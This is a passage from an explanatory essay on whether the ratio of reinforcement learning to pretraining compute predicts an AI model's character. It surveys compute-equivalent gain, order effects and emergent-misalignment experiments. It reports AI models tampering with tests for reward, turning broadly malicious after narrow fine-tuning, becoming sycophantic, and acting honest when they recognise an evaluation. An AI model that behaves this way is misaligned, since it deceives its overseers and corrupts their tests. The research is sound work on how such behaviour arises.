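| Writing 100 solutions and choosing one with a second model | over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| InstructGPT (SFT and RLHF) | over 3,900 on following instructions; over 130 on some other tests; none on many | 0.31% | unchanged |

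Most of the methods had a CEG above 5, and the fine-tuning they required typically used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining. But the individual figures are rough. The estimate for step-by-step reasoning relies on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training data for its size. This made extra pretraining look less useful than it is, and estimates based on newer models were much lower. Fitting a curve to a few scores could also produce absurd results. For a model fine-tuned on scientific papers and combined with voting among its answers, one fit gave a CEG of 12 on a general science test and 1.2 million on a mathematics test.

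InstructGPT is the example closest to later RL. Human judges compared its answers with those of other models. SFT improved its results with the judges more than a 30-fold increase in model size would have, and RLHF then improved them more than a further 130-fold increase would have, for a combined figure of 3,900. Davidson and colleagues call this figure too optimistic, because RLHF had trained the model to win this kind of comparison. The same training did not improve its results on many standard language tests.

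### Estimates for reasoning models

In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Epoch AI applied compute-equivalent gain (CEG) to the first models with extensive RL on reasoning. It fitted an S-shaped curve relating the scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their pretraining compute. It then found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score and divided that by the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely starting point. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, the CEG was about 9.

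Estimates of the gain for other tests and for Anthropic's Claude models ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Epoch AI thinks these reasoning models most likely used less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from. If so, at the central estimate, the added training improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in the original training compute would have.

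The compute-equivalent gain depended heavily on the test. With a large thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as high on a mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of the tests in Epoch AI's collection. Most published tests also have answers that are easy to check, which favours models trained by RL on such tasks.

Epoch AI did not estimate a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) for DeepSeek because it had too few DeepSeek models to fit a curve. R1-Zero therefore has no CEG to compare with its other ratios. A very large CEG may also correspond to a pretraining run that nobody could carry out, because there is not enough text.

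### Training or longer answers

RL on reasoning improves what a model does with a given number of tokens, but it also makes the model write more of them. Longer answers can raise a score without any further training, and the developer pays for them every time someone uses the model. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of a reasoning model therefore combines a gain from training with a gain from using more compute at inference, when the model answers.

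One way to separate the gain from training from the gain from longer thinking is to use Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose extended thinking can be turned on or off. Epoch AI divided the model's CEG with extended thinking by its CEG without it, and concluded that the two sources contributed about equally. CEGs multiply, so if the total were 10, each source would contribute a factor of about 3.2. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its presumed starting point, so some of the gain attributed to training may come from longer answers.

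In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used Epoch AI's data to compare the same two models at equal answer length. The older model scored only slightly below the newer one's trend. Most of the improvement came from answers up to about 30 times as long.

The split also depends on how one does the accounting. Take a model with these invented scores:

| | 1,000 tokens per answer | 30,000 tokens per answer |
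|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 32% |
| After RL | 40% | 70% |

If we add RL first, it accounts for 10 points and longer answers account for 30. If we add length first, it accounts for 2 points and RL for 38. The splits differ because 28 of the 40 points require both RL and longer answers, since the model had to learn from RL how to use a long answer. Crediting those 28 points to inference makes sense if we want to know who pays for the improvement, but crediting them to RL makes more sense if we want to know what RL did to the model.

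Answer length can also rise and fall during a single run. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that RL for the model included a penalty on thinking time. On the AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its answers again. A split between training and inference calculated at one point in that run would be wrong at another.

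Compute-equivalent gain (CEG) has a serious flaw as a measure of how much RL changed a model, because it also reflects how many tokens the model uses to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's CEG tends to rise with the number of tokens it may use, even though its weights are the same with or without extended thinking.

### What further RL achieves

The prediction that RL will overtake pretraining depends on how much each further increase in RL improves the model. Ord estimated this in November 2025 from two charts that OpenAI had published with o1. Both plot the model's AIME score against compute on a logarithmic scale, and the score rises roughly in a straight line over a 100-fold increase in compute. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more RL compute. The RL line is about half as steep, so Ord concludes that RL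 compute has to grow 10,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

In a later OpenAI chart, the score rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold across o1 and o3. Ord's figure is a round number. Taken literally, the scores in the first RL chart imply that a 60-point gain needs about 4,300 times as much RL compute, and the scores in the later chart imply about 7,400 times as much. By either estimate, RL is still a much slower way to raise the score.

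Ord also makes a rougher conversion to pretraining. Two earlier estimates, one of them from a study of board games, suggest that 1,000 times more inference improves performance about as much as 100 times more pretraining. Combined with the first result, this means RL must grow a million-fold to match a 100-fold increase in pretraining. A tenfold increase in RL would then have a CEG of 10^(1/3), or about 2.2.

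The extra compute needed for that gain depends on how large RL already is. Raising RL from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute adds about 9% to total training compute. If RL already equals pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimates that the gain is a factor of 2.2 in both cases. RL could therefore come to dominate training compute while what it achieves grows much more slowly, which weakens a pessimistic argument based on compute alone. Ord links the poor returns to the small amount of information in each rollout.

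In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, Epoch AI accepts that extra inference is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve that way, but considers the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin. The slopes come from few data points and can depend on details that OpenAI has not disclosed. Better algorithms and training tasks can also make the RL line steeper. In one comparison of RL methods, at much smaller scale than o1, the best had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while RL was a small part of the budget.

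According to the reply, the cost of long answers also falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its price per token was higher, but the total cost still fell by a factor of about three in eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. This matters more for Ord's economic argument than for the effect of RL on a model, but it also means that the inference part of a CEG measured at a model's release soon becomes cheaper.

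### Curves that level off

No score can exceed 100%, so a straight line against the logarithm of compute must eventually bend. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* uses this formula for the pass rate R after RL compute C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the pass rate before RL and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has achieved half its eventual gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. With R₀ = 20%, A = 60%, C_mid = 1,000 GPU-hours and B = 1, the pass rate is 40% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 56% after 10,000 and just under 60% after 100,000. The first tenfold increase adds 16 percentage points and the second adds 3.

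The formula held up in a run of 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion weights.

The ceiling on the score could change for reasons largely unrelated to the amount of RL. In one recipe, more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model outperformed the 8-billion-weight model using a sixth of the RL compute. Near the ceiling, more RL barely raises the score, so no amount of RL can match what a better pretrained model would achieve.

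The ceiling is hard to estimate from the early part of a run. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, an S-shaped curve and a straight line fitted the first 200 steps about equally well. When the runs continued to step 350, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off. Predictions were also less reliable for programming and planning tests than for mathematics.

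### No fixed exchange rate

Shen and colleagues studied the trade-off between the stages directly, by giving RL to chess models with different amounts of pretraining. They fitted this formula:

score = f(pretraining loss) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(RL compute / reference compute)

N is the number of weights and T is the number of pretraining tokens. A lower pretraining loss raises the score at a given amount of RL, and more pretraining tokens increase g, the gain from each tenfold increase in RL. The gain from RL therefore depends partly on the amount of pretraining before it. A language model with 1 billion weights showed the same pattern in mathematics.

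For the smallest model in the comparison, with 20 million weights, the best share of compute for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. At the best split, one more FLOP must raise the score by the same amount in either stage, or moving compute between them would improve it. Comparing the gain from the last FLOP in each stage would therefore give a ratio of 1 for any developer who uses the best split, whether RL takes 5% of the budget or 32%.

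The exchange rate also depends on how the models are scored. RL greatly improved how often the chess models solved a puzzle on a single attempt. For the larger models, it hardly improved the share of puzzles they solved at least once in 16 attempts, and extra pretraining was often the better use of compute. The same RL would have a CEG well above 1 by the first score and close to 1 by the second. Meta reports that both scores rose steadily during RL on Muse Spark, but it measured them on the training problems.

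CEG also depends on the base model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports that RL on the same mathematics problems moved the performance of a Qwen model and a Gemma model in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. On those tasks, the same training could have a CEG above 1 for one model and below 1 for the other. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) similarly finds that the returns to RL depend on compute and on how the base model and the training problems interact.

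### Honesty and cheating

Compute-equivalent gain (CEG) works for skills because more pretraining usually improves them, so RL's effect can be expressed as the amount of extra pretraining compute that would produce the same improvement. There is no agreed curve relating pretraining compute to honesty or willingness to cheat.

The closest figures in Davidson and colleagues come from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights scored higher than GPT-3 with 175 billion, so its CEG was more than 130. The small model would also have scored higher if extra pretraining did nothing for truthfulness, in which case no amount of pretraining would be equivalent to SFT and RLHF. The result therefore doesn't establish that SFT and RLHF did as much for honesty as a 130-fold increase in pretraining. Davidson and colleagues warn that a high CEG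 may reflect a test on which scale doesn't help. Answering TruthfulQA's questions correctly also takes knowledge, so the test measures more than honesty.

CEG is undefined for some behaviours. Davidson and colleagues give no CEG for many AI agents, because a language model without the surrounding software could not do the tasks however much pretraining it had. Dispositions can raise the same problem. Suppose RL teaches a model to tamper with its tests in 20% of difficult programming tasks, while base models of every size do so in 1%. No amount of pretraining produces the 20% rate, so the CEG ratio has no numerator.

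A downward-sloping curve causes a different problem. If larger base models tampered less often because they could solve more tasks properly, a model that RL had taught to tamper might do so as often as a base model trained with a thousandth of the compute. Its CEG would be 0.001, as if RL had undone nearly all of pretraining. But the same rate would reflect different dispositions, because the small model would tamper when it couldn't do the task, while the RL-trained model would tamper because doing so had earned reward.

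### A disposition-equivalent gain

One could keep the idea of equivalence and replace general pretraining with text chosen to change a particular behaviour:

1. Choose a behaviour and a set of situations, such as tampering with tests in tasks where the model knows how to do it.
2. Measure how often the model does this before and after RL.
3. Train a copy of the model from before RL on human-written text that should change the behaviour in the same direction.
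4. Count the tokens the copy needs to reach the same rate.

If RL raised tampering from 1% to 10%, and the copy reached 10% after 50 million tokens, RL would be equivalent to 50 million tokens of that text for that behaviour. This measure would exclude rollouts that didn't affect the behaviour and would put both kinds of training in the same unit. Counting how much human text it takes to bring the RL model back to 1% would also show how firmly RL had established the behaviour.

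The result would depend on the text, because forum posts by programmers boasting about fake test results would probably work much faster than ordinary web pages. Researchers could make different RL runs comparable by agreeing on a standard collection of text, although the number of tokens would still be somewhat arbitrary. As Anthropic's cheating experiment showed, matching one behaviour would not guarantee matching others, so a developer would need to measure many behaviours and could get a different equivalent for each.

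Even the first measurement is difficult when models can recognize tests. Meta reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, tested a late pre-release version of Muse Spark and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed in any model. Muse Spark often identified a scenario as an "alignment trap" and reasoned that it should be honest because it was being evaluated. Meta's follow-up found initial evidence that this awareness may affect behaviour on a small subset of alignment tests. If RL made a model better at recognizing tests, its measured honesty could rise even if it were no more honest in ordinary use. The token count would then reflect a gain in test recognition rather than in honesty.

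## The view that the two stages have no common unit

All the measures so far depend on a choice that someone could reasonably make differently, such as which prompts to use for KL divergence or which text to treat as equivalent to RL. One explanation is that no right choice exists, because a ratio requires two amounts in the same unit, and pretraining and RL may have no common unit.

Even if pretraining and RL were measured in a common unit such as FLOP, it might be impossible to say how much of a model's character came from each. This would be the case if they combine in a similar way to the width and height of a rectangle. If a rectangle is 2 metres wide and 3 metres high, the ratio of width to height is 2 to 3, but nobody can say how many of its 6 square metres come from the width, because width and height multiply.

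### Three separate claims

"The stages have no common unit" can mean any of three things:

1. No unit exists that applies to both stages.
2. Several units exist, but they disagree.
3. A unit exists, but it says nothing about dispositions.

Anyone with the training records can count FLOP or trained tokens in both stages, so the stages do have common units for what goes into training. The view that they have none is more plausible as a claim about effects, meaning that nobody can divide the finished model into a part due to pretraining and a part due to RL.

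R1-Zero's ratios range from 4.3% down to 0.000016%, depending on the unit. This doesn't make every unit wrong, but anyone who cites one ratio has to justify choosing it. Even if every unit gave 1%, that number could still be useless for predicting whether a model cheats.

### The effect of RL depends on the starting model

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights, on identical RL data. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens, and the other had received only 5 billion more tokens, from the start of mid-training. Each checkpoint wrote answers to arithmetic problems, and the team assigned rewards to the answers at random. The team then trained both checkpoints on each set of answers, with the same rewards, for 500 updates, and repeated this 16 times.

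| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

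For each set of answers, the two checkpoints had the same number of rollouts, trained tokens, optimizer steps and rewards, but the later checkpoint gained about five to seven times as much on average. Its higher starting accuracy does not fully explain the difference, because two other OLMo checkpoints that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs when the team rewarded correct answers.

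Random rewards can help because a prompt may bring out useful behaviour that some of the updates then happen to strengthen. In another test, the team replaced each problem with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy never went above 23%.

Small differences in pretraining data can also determine whether RL works. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small models on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic problems, set in places such as a zoo or a school. They kept the total amount of pretraining fixed, varied the share of problems that came from one rare setting, and then gave every model the same RL. When the rare setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, RL failed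 to teach the models to solve problems in it. At 1%, RL succeeded even on the hardest problems, although the pretraining examples from that setting were all very simple.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, explains results of this kind by whether the base model ever writes a complete solution and whether it has the separate skills that a solution requires. RL can easily amplify solutions that the model already writes. If the model has only the separate skills, it has to discover how to combine them during RL, and if it lacks the skills too, it probably needs other training first. In Qu's experiments, some models could perform every separate step reliably but learned nothing from RL because they never produced a complete solution. A modest amount of supervised training on combined steps was enough to make RL work. Qu concludes that whether RL teaches new abilities or amplifies old ones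 depends on the base model.

These experiments concern skills, but some evidence suggests that dispositions show the same dependence. Marks and colleagues cite work by Tice and colleagues (2026), who added descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to pretraining data and found that the post-trained assistant behaved worse. Descriptions of well-behaved systems had the opposite effect.

### An example with three characters

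*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* breaks the prediction of a model's motivations into two parts: how strongly training selects for the behaviour a motivation produces, and how likely the motivation was to begin with. A small calculation shows why the two parts do not simply add together.

Suppose a base model plays one of three characters when it gets a programming task. The diligent character tries to fix the code, the timid one gives up, and the cheat tampers with the tests. The tests are faulty, so only tampering earns a reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the policy that RL with a KL penalty aims for:

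new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reward is 1 for cheating and 0 otherwise, and β is 0.36, RL multiplies the odds of cheating by about 16, which is 4 bits of evidence. The table applies this to two base models.

| | Diligent | Timid | Cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A before RL | 80% | 19% | 1% |
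| Model A after RL | 69.6% | 16.5% | 13.9% |
| Model B before RL | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Model B after RL | 15% | 5% | 80% |

The same evidence leaves model A mostly diligent and turns model B into a cheat most of the time.

Suppose the two models differ only because B's pretraining included extra text about cheating. Compared with model A before RL, the extra text alone adds 19 percentage points to the probability of the cheat, RL alone adds about 13, and the two together add 79. The remaining 47 points appear only when both are present, so there is no principled way to assign them to one stage.

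A good reply is to measure odds instead of probabilities. The extra text raises the cheat's odds from 1:99 to 1:4, which is 4.6 bits, and RL adds 4 bits whichever model it starts from. These contributions can be added together, so RL contributed 0.87 times as much as the text. In this example, the two stages therefore have a common unit, which is a bit of evidence for a particular character.

This unit is harder to apply to real training, for two reasons. First, it can compare RL with some extra text but not with all of pretraining, because a network with random weights simulates none of the characters, so there are no starting odds. Second, equal amounts of RL may not supply equal evidence. In a group of eight rollouts, the cheat would appear at least once 83% of the time in model B but only 8% in model A, so the same number of rollouts would usually give B more evidence.

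The formula is also an idealization. *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (Ortega, 2026) treats exact Bayesian updating as a special case of this kind of RL. Marks and colleagues call the idea that fine-tuning only reweights what the base model already contains "somewhat too strong for the empirical evidence", citing small models that seem to have learned difficult chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning.

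### RL without pretraining

The same RL applied to random weights would achieve almost nothing. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) points out that the weights don't change if no rollout succeeds. Learning chess and Go from random weights was easier for networks because even random moves win some games. Shen and colleagues note that a language model has far more possible outputs, and that a random output would almost never earn a reward.

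*Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) describes an experiment that briefly trained a randomly initialized language model on next-word prediction, then alternated prediction with RL on a summarization game. Even after this pretraining, the reward did not rise in any of four runs, and the models began writing nonsense.

RL can still work after fairly little pretraining. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied RL to a model with 1 billion weights after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining. Its score on simple word problems rose from about 2% to 18%, although some runs that started this early failed.

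If each stage's importance is measured by how much of a model's score would be lost without it, the two shares can add up to more than 100%, so they can't be shares of one total. R1-Zero scored 77.9% on the AIME, compared with 15.6% before RL. Without RL it would lose 80% of its score, and without pretraining it would presumably lose all of it, which adds up to 180%.

RL can't work without pretraining, but this dependence doesn't support the optimist's view. A model needs pretraining to play a malicious character just as much as a kind one, so the dependence doesn't show which character RL will strengthen.

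### Order effects

If the stages' contributions added up, their order wouldn't matter. Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, tested this with on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores every token that a student model writes. The student had 4 billion weights and the teacher 14 billion. RL raised one copy of the student to an average of 38.5% on seven mathematics and science tests. Distillation, a single pass through about 17,000 problems, then lowered it to 28.4%. A copy distilled without RL ended at 29.2%, so the earlier RL left no benefit. When distillation came first, it gave RL a better starting point than SFT did.

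*SRFT* (2025) also found that SFT after RL gave worse results on every test, while RL after SFT brought substantial gains. The paper suggests that RL leaves a model less able to learn from later training.

The order of training can even change the kind of effect RL has. Bansal and colleagues measured how often a model solved a problem in one attempt and how often it solved it at least once in 32 attempts. RL applied directly to a pretrained model improved both rates. When SFT on the same problems came first, RL still improved the single-attempt rate but slightly reduced the 32-attempt rate.

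Swapping the order of two stages can leave the compute, tokens and steps of each one unchanged. A ratio of totals would then be the same for both orders, even though the models are different. It would also not show that a short late stage can undo an earlier one, as distillation did here.

### Stages that overlap

To compute a ratio, one must also be able to tell the stages apart. This is difficult when part of what counts as pretraining is the result of someone else's RL. In the earlier example, company B trains on reasoning that company A's model learned to write through RL. The same now happens in pretraining. The web data used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base included many answers by OpenAI's models. Marks and colleagues observe that information about earlier chatbots appears to influence the characters that current assistants play, and raise the possibility that successive generations build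 up a concept of an AI assistant in this way. They suggest, for example, that emotional language in a new model might imitate earlier assistants.

Developers can also use RL inside pretraining. *RLP* (2025) does this on ordinary text, towards the end of pretraining:

1. The model reads part of a document and writes a short chain of thought.
2. It predicts the text that comes next.
3. The reward is how much the chain of thought improved the prediction.

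For instance, if the chain of thought raised the probability of the correct next token from 10% to 40%, the gain would be 2 bits. The method raised the average score on eight mathematics and science tests by 19% for a model with 1.7 billion weights.

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) similarly rewards a model for reasoning its way to the correct next token, and contrasts LeCun's "cherry-on-top cake" with a "cherry cake". *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has the model predict a whole segment of a document and bases the reward on how the prediction compares with the original text.

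All three methods count as RL if judged by the form of their loss, because the model generates text and learns from a reward. But the reward comes from predicting text written mostly by people, so an optimist could reasonably count the methods as imitation. A company that adopted one of them could report using far more RL compute without giving its model any new incentive to cheat on tests.

Bansal and colleagues combined the two kinds of training even more closely. At each step, they computed an RL update and an SFT update from the same weights and applied the average. One can still count the compute for each. But both started from the same pretraining checkpoint, so the weight change or KL divergence from that checkpoint measures their combined effect, and no intermediate version of the model separates RL's part from SFT's.

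### What ratios can still do

Ratios can still rank runs that share a recipe. In model A, 2 bits of evidence for the cheat would raise its probability to 3.9%, 4 bits to 13.9% and 8 bits to 72%. Ranking these runs by their amount of RL gives the right order, but cheating doesn't rise in proportion to RL, since doubling the evidence from 4 bits to 8 makes cheating five times as common. In practice the ranking holds only on average. When Mao and colleagues repeated their runs, the final scores varied widely, partly because the rewards were random.

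Marginal comparisons also make sense when shares do not. Making the rectangle 10 centimetres wider adds 0.3 square metres, and making it 10 centimetres higher adds 0.2. Similarly, a developer can ask whether the next unit of compute would help more in pretraining or RL. Shen and colleagues used their fitted formula to compare 400 ways of dividing each compute budget. The best share of compute for RL rose from about 20% for a chess model with 50 million weights to 28% for one with 680 million. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) extends this approach to pretraining, SFT and RL, and finds diminishing returns from SFT before RL.

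A marginal comparison measures the effect of the next step in training and does not explain how the model reached its present state. After the first 4 bits of evidence, one more bit would raise the cheat's probability by 10.5 percentage points in model A and 8.9 in model B. The next increment of RL would move A more, although RL so far has moved B much more.

Reporting several measures makes it harder to pick whichever one suits an argument. If one run exceeds another in compute, optimizer steps, reward bits and KL divergence, switching between those units can't reverse the order. But when the measures conflict, reporting them all doesn't settle how to weigh them, and adding more measures doesn't help if none of them track dispositions.

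### Which ratio arguments fail

If the effects of the two stages do not add, two common arguments fail. The optimistic one is that because RL is 1% of training, only about 1% of the model's character comes from it. The pessimistic one is that RL becomes the main source of a model's character once it uses more compute than pretraining, but nothing special need happen when the two are equal. Kokotajlo's scenario loses its numerical threshold, but its mechanism is still possible, since long training on difficult tasks could change what "honest" means to a model at any ratio of RL to pretraining compute.

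If this view is right, compute-equivalent gain also can't serve as a general exchange rate between the two stages, though it can still describe one base model on one test. Researchers can still make conditional forecasts, for example that ten times as much of the same RL will take a particular model further from its starting point. They can also make cautious generalizations from experience. If many models with little RL have stayed humanlike, a new one with a similar recipe probably will too. But it can be hard to tell whether recipes are similar. For example, nobody outside Cursor knows how much of the compute for its Composer models went to mid-training.

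If the only problem is that different units give different ratios, anyone making the ratio argument has to defend their choice of unit. But if we can't infer anything about dispositions from any of the units, both the optimistic and pessimistic versions of the argument fail, including their forecasts of how more RL will affect character. Only experiments that measure dispositions directly can settle that question.

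## Whether a small update can change a model's character

The optimistic argument assumes that a model keeps most of its character when later training is small compared with pretraining. Researchers can test this without first choosing a unit for measuring training, by giving a model very little further training and checking how it behaves in situations unrelated to that training. If its behaviour changes broadly, a low ratio of RL to pretraining doesn't show that the earlier character survived.

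### Insecure code and bad advice

Betley and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and several open models on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained an unmentioned security hole. The models learned to write insecure code and also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The team called this "emergent misalignment".

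The effect depended on what the code implied about its author. Giordani's *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), summarizing the controls, reports that the effect did not appear after training on secure code or on insecure code framed as educational. Anthropic's cheating experiment showed the same pattern when the prompts asked the model to cheat.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result with GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, with 6,000 examples for each. One model, fine-tuned only on incorrect advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Each set of bad advice caused more misalignment than the insecure code did, and correct advice caused none. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, while for code it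 took 75% bad examples.

The strength of the effect varies. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it "far from universal" across 12 open models with 8 to 671 billion weights. The training data may explain some of the variation. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 7-billion-weight Qwen model gave misaligned answers to 4% of general questions after training on insecure code, but to 20 to 26% after training on bad legal, medical or security advice.

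Even where the effect is strong, it doesn't change all of a model's behavior. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice and saw little change on a standard test of whether it helps with harmful requests. The model mostly gave harmful answers to harmless questions. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment spreads more easily to new subjects than to new tasks. For example, a model that has learned to give bad medical advice is more likely to give bad financial advice than to write misleading summaries.

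### How little training it took

Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest training setup that still produces emergent misalignment. According to Wang and colleagues, Turner's team found emergent misalignment in models with only 0.5 billion weights, and also when they trained just a rank-1 LoRA adapter on one weight matrix. Some of the team's models with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent.

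Rao and colleagues repeated the rank-1 experiment on Qwen2.5-14B. The largest matrices in that model's layers are 5,120 by 13,824, so a rank-1 adapter for one of them has at most 18,944 trainable numbers (5,120 + 13,824), about one for every 780,000 weights in the model.

The table compares this kind of fine-tuning with R1-Zero's RL, which was itself small beside pretraining.

| Measure | Narrow fine-tuning | R1-Zero's RL |
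|---|---|---|
| Examples or rollouts | 6,000 | 5.3 million |
| Optimizer steps | about 700 | 10,400 |
| Tokens | at most 12 million | about 27 billion |

The token figure assumes that every example filled the maximum length of 2,048 tokens, and most were probably far shorter.

The change in how often a model misbehaves gives a lower limit on the KL divergence. In experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, training on bad medical advice raised the rate of misaligned answers to general questions from 0.08% to 19.75%. That change requires an average reverse KL of at least 1.3 bits per answer on those questions. The true value must be higher, because the answers surely changed in other ways too, but the minimum is well below the 10 bits in the earlier example of a model that starts opening every answer with "Okay".

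Unlike the other measures, weight change may not be small. A rank-1 adapter has few trainable parameters, but it can alter all 71 million weights in its matrix, about 0.5% of the model. The setup also multiplies the adapter's output by a large constant, so the distance the weights move need not be small. TinyLoRA likewise trained only 13 parameters but changed many more weights.

Some dispositions need even fewer examples. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) created sycophantic models for testing with 10 passes over about 20 examples. Sycophancy is a disposition, though a narrower one than general malice.

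### Why narrow training has broad effects

A model trained on bad medical advice can learn only to give such advice, or it can become generally misaligned. Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared models with these two outcomes. According to a summary by Kaczér and colleagues, general misalignment required a smaller change in the weights, measured by its norm, and was more stable. A KL penalty could suppress general misalignment, but the misalignment returned after a little training without the penalty. The forum post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that the generally misaligned models also consistently reached a lower loss on the narrow training data.

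This is a serious problem for weight change as a measure of character, because the kind of model whose behaviour changed more broadly had the smaller change in weights.

A plausible explanation is that "give bad advice" is a simpler rule than "give bad advice if the question is about medicine". The narrow rule requires the model to keep two ways of behaving and to choose between them depending on the subject.

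In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to reach a narrow solution by varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training. No schedule gave clearly better general behaviour at the same or lower training loss. In most of their experiments, the better a model fitted the narrow data, the more misaligned it became elsewhere.

Kaczér and colleagues found that adding examples to the training data worked much better than a KL penalty. They added about 270 examples, or 5%, to a training set of 5,400. The added examples were ordinary harmless exchanges, chosen because misaligned models assigned them a much lower probability than an aligned model did.

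| Bad training data | Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| Medical | KL penalty | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| Medical | 5% harmless examples | 1.5% | 52.4% |
| Legal | None | 25.3% | 22.7% |
| Legal | KL penalty | 2.2% | 8.7% |
| Legal | 5% harmless examples | 0.8% | 21.7% |

With the added examples, the models still learned to give bad advice in the trained field but mostly behaved well elsewhere. For the medical data, two runs differed by only 5% in the number of examples but 13-fold in general misalignment, a difference that no ratio based on the amount of training could predict.

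The KL penalty reduced both kinds of misalignment. It also prevented the model from learning a harmless task, arithmetic with the meanings of the operators swapped, on which ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38% accuracy. So keeping KL low protects a model's character to some extent, but by limiting large changes of any kind.

### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Almost all of these experiments used SFT, and the results might not carry over to RL.

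Wang and colleagues tested this by training o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, in separate runs for programming and for health, legal and car-maintenance advice. Significant misalignment appeared in many of these fields and increased during training, although it took substantially more steps than with supervised fine-tuning. Later versions became less coherent, so the team evaluated the last one that was still mostly coherent.

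RL rewards convey very little information, so the team infers that general misalignment must be "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. This is consistent with the earlier estimate that about 10 bits could be enough to select a character the base model rarely plays.

The starting model mattered more in RL than in SFT. A version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version, but in the SFT experiments with GPT-4o, safety training made little difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that on-policy training depends more on what the model already does.

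RL can also shift a model's preferences when the task is an ordinary game that involves no bad advice. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to maximize its payoff in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect, then behaved more selfishly in tests unrelated to the game, such as dividing money with another player. This is a milder change than general malice.

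Askin and colleagues used a misaligned teacher and harmless prompts to study on-policy distillation, which, like RL, trains a model on its own answers. The table gives some results for Llama-3.1-8B after three rounds of training.

| Model | Training samples per round | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | none | 6.7% |
| Student after distillation on varied prompts | 1,200 | 67.2% |
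| Student after distillation on mathematics problems | 7,500 | 24.5% |
| Misaligned teacher | not applicable | 83.3% |

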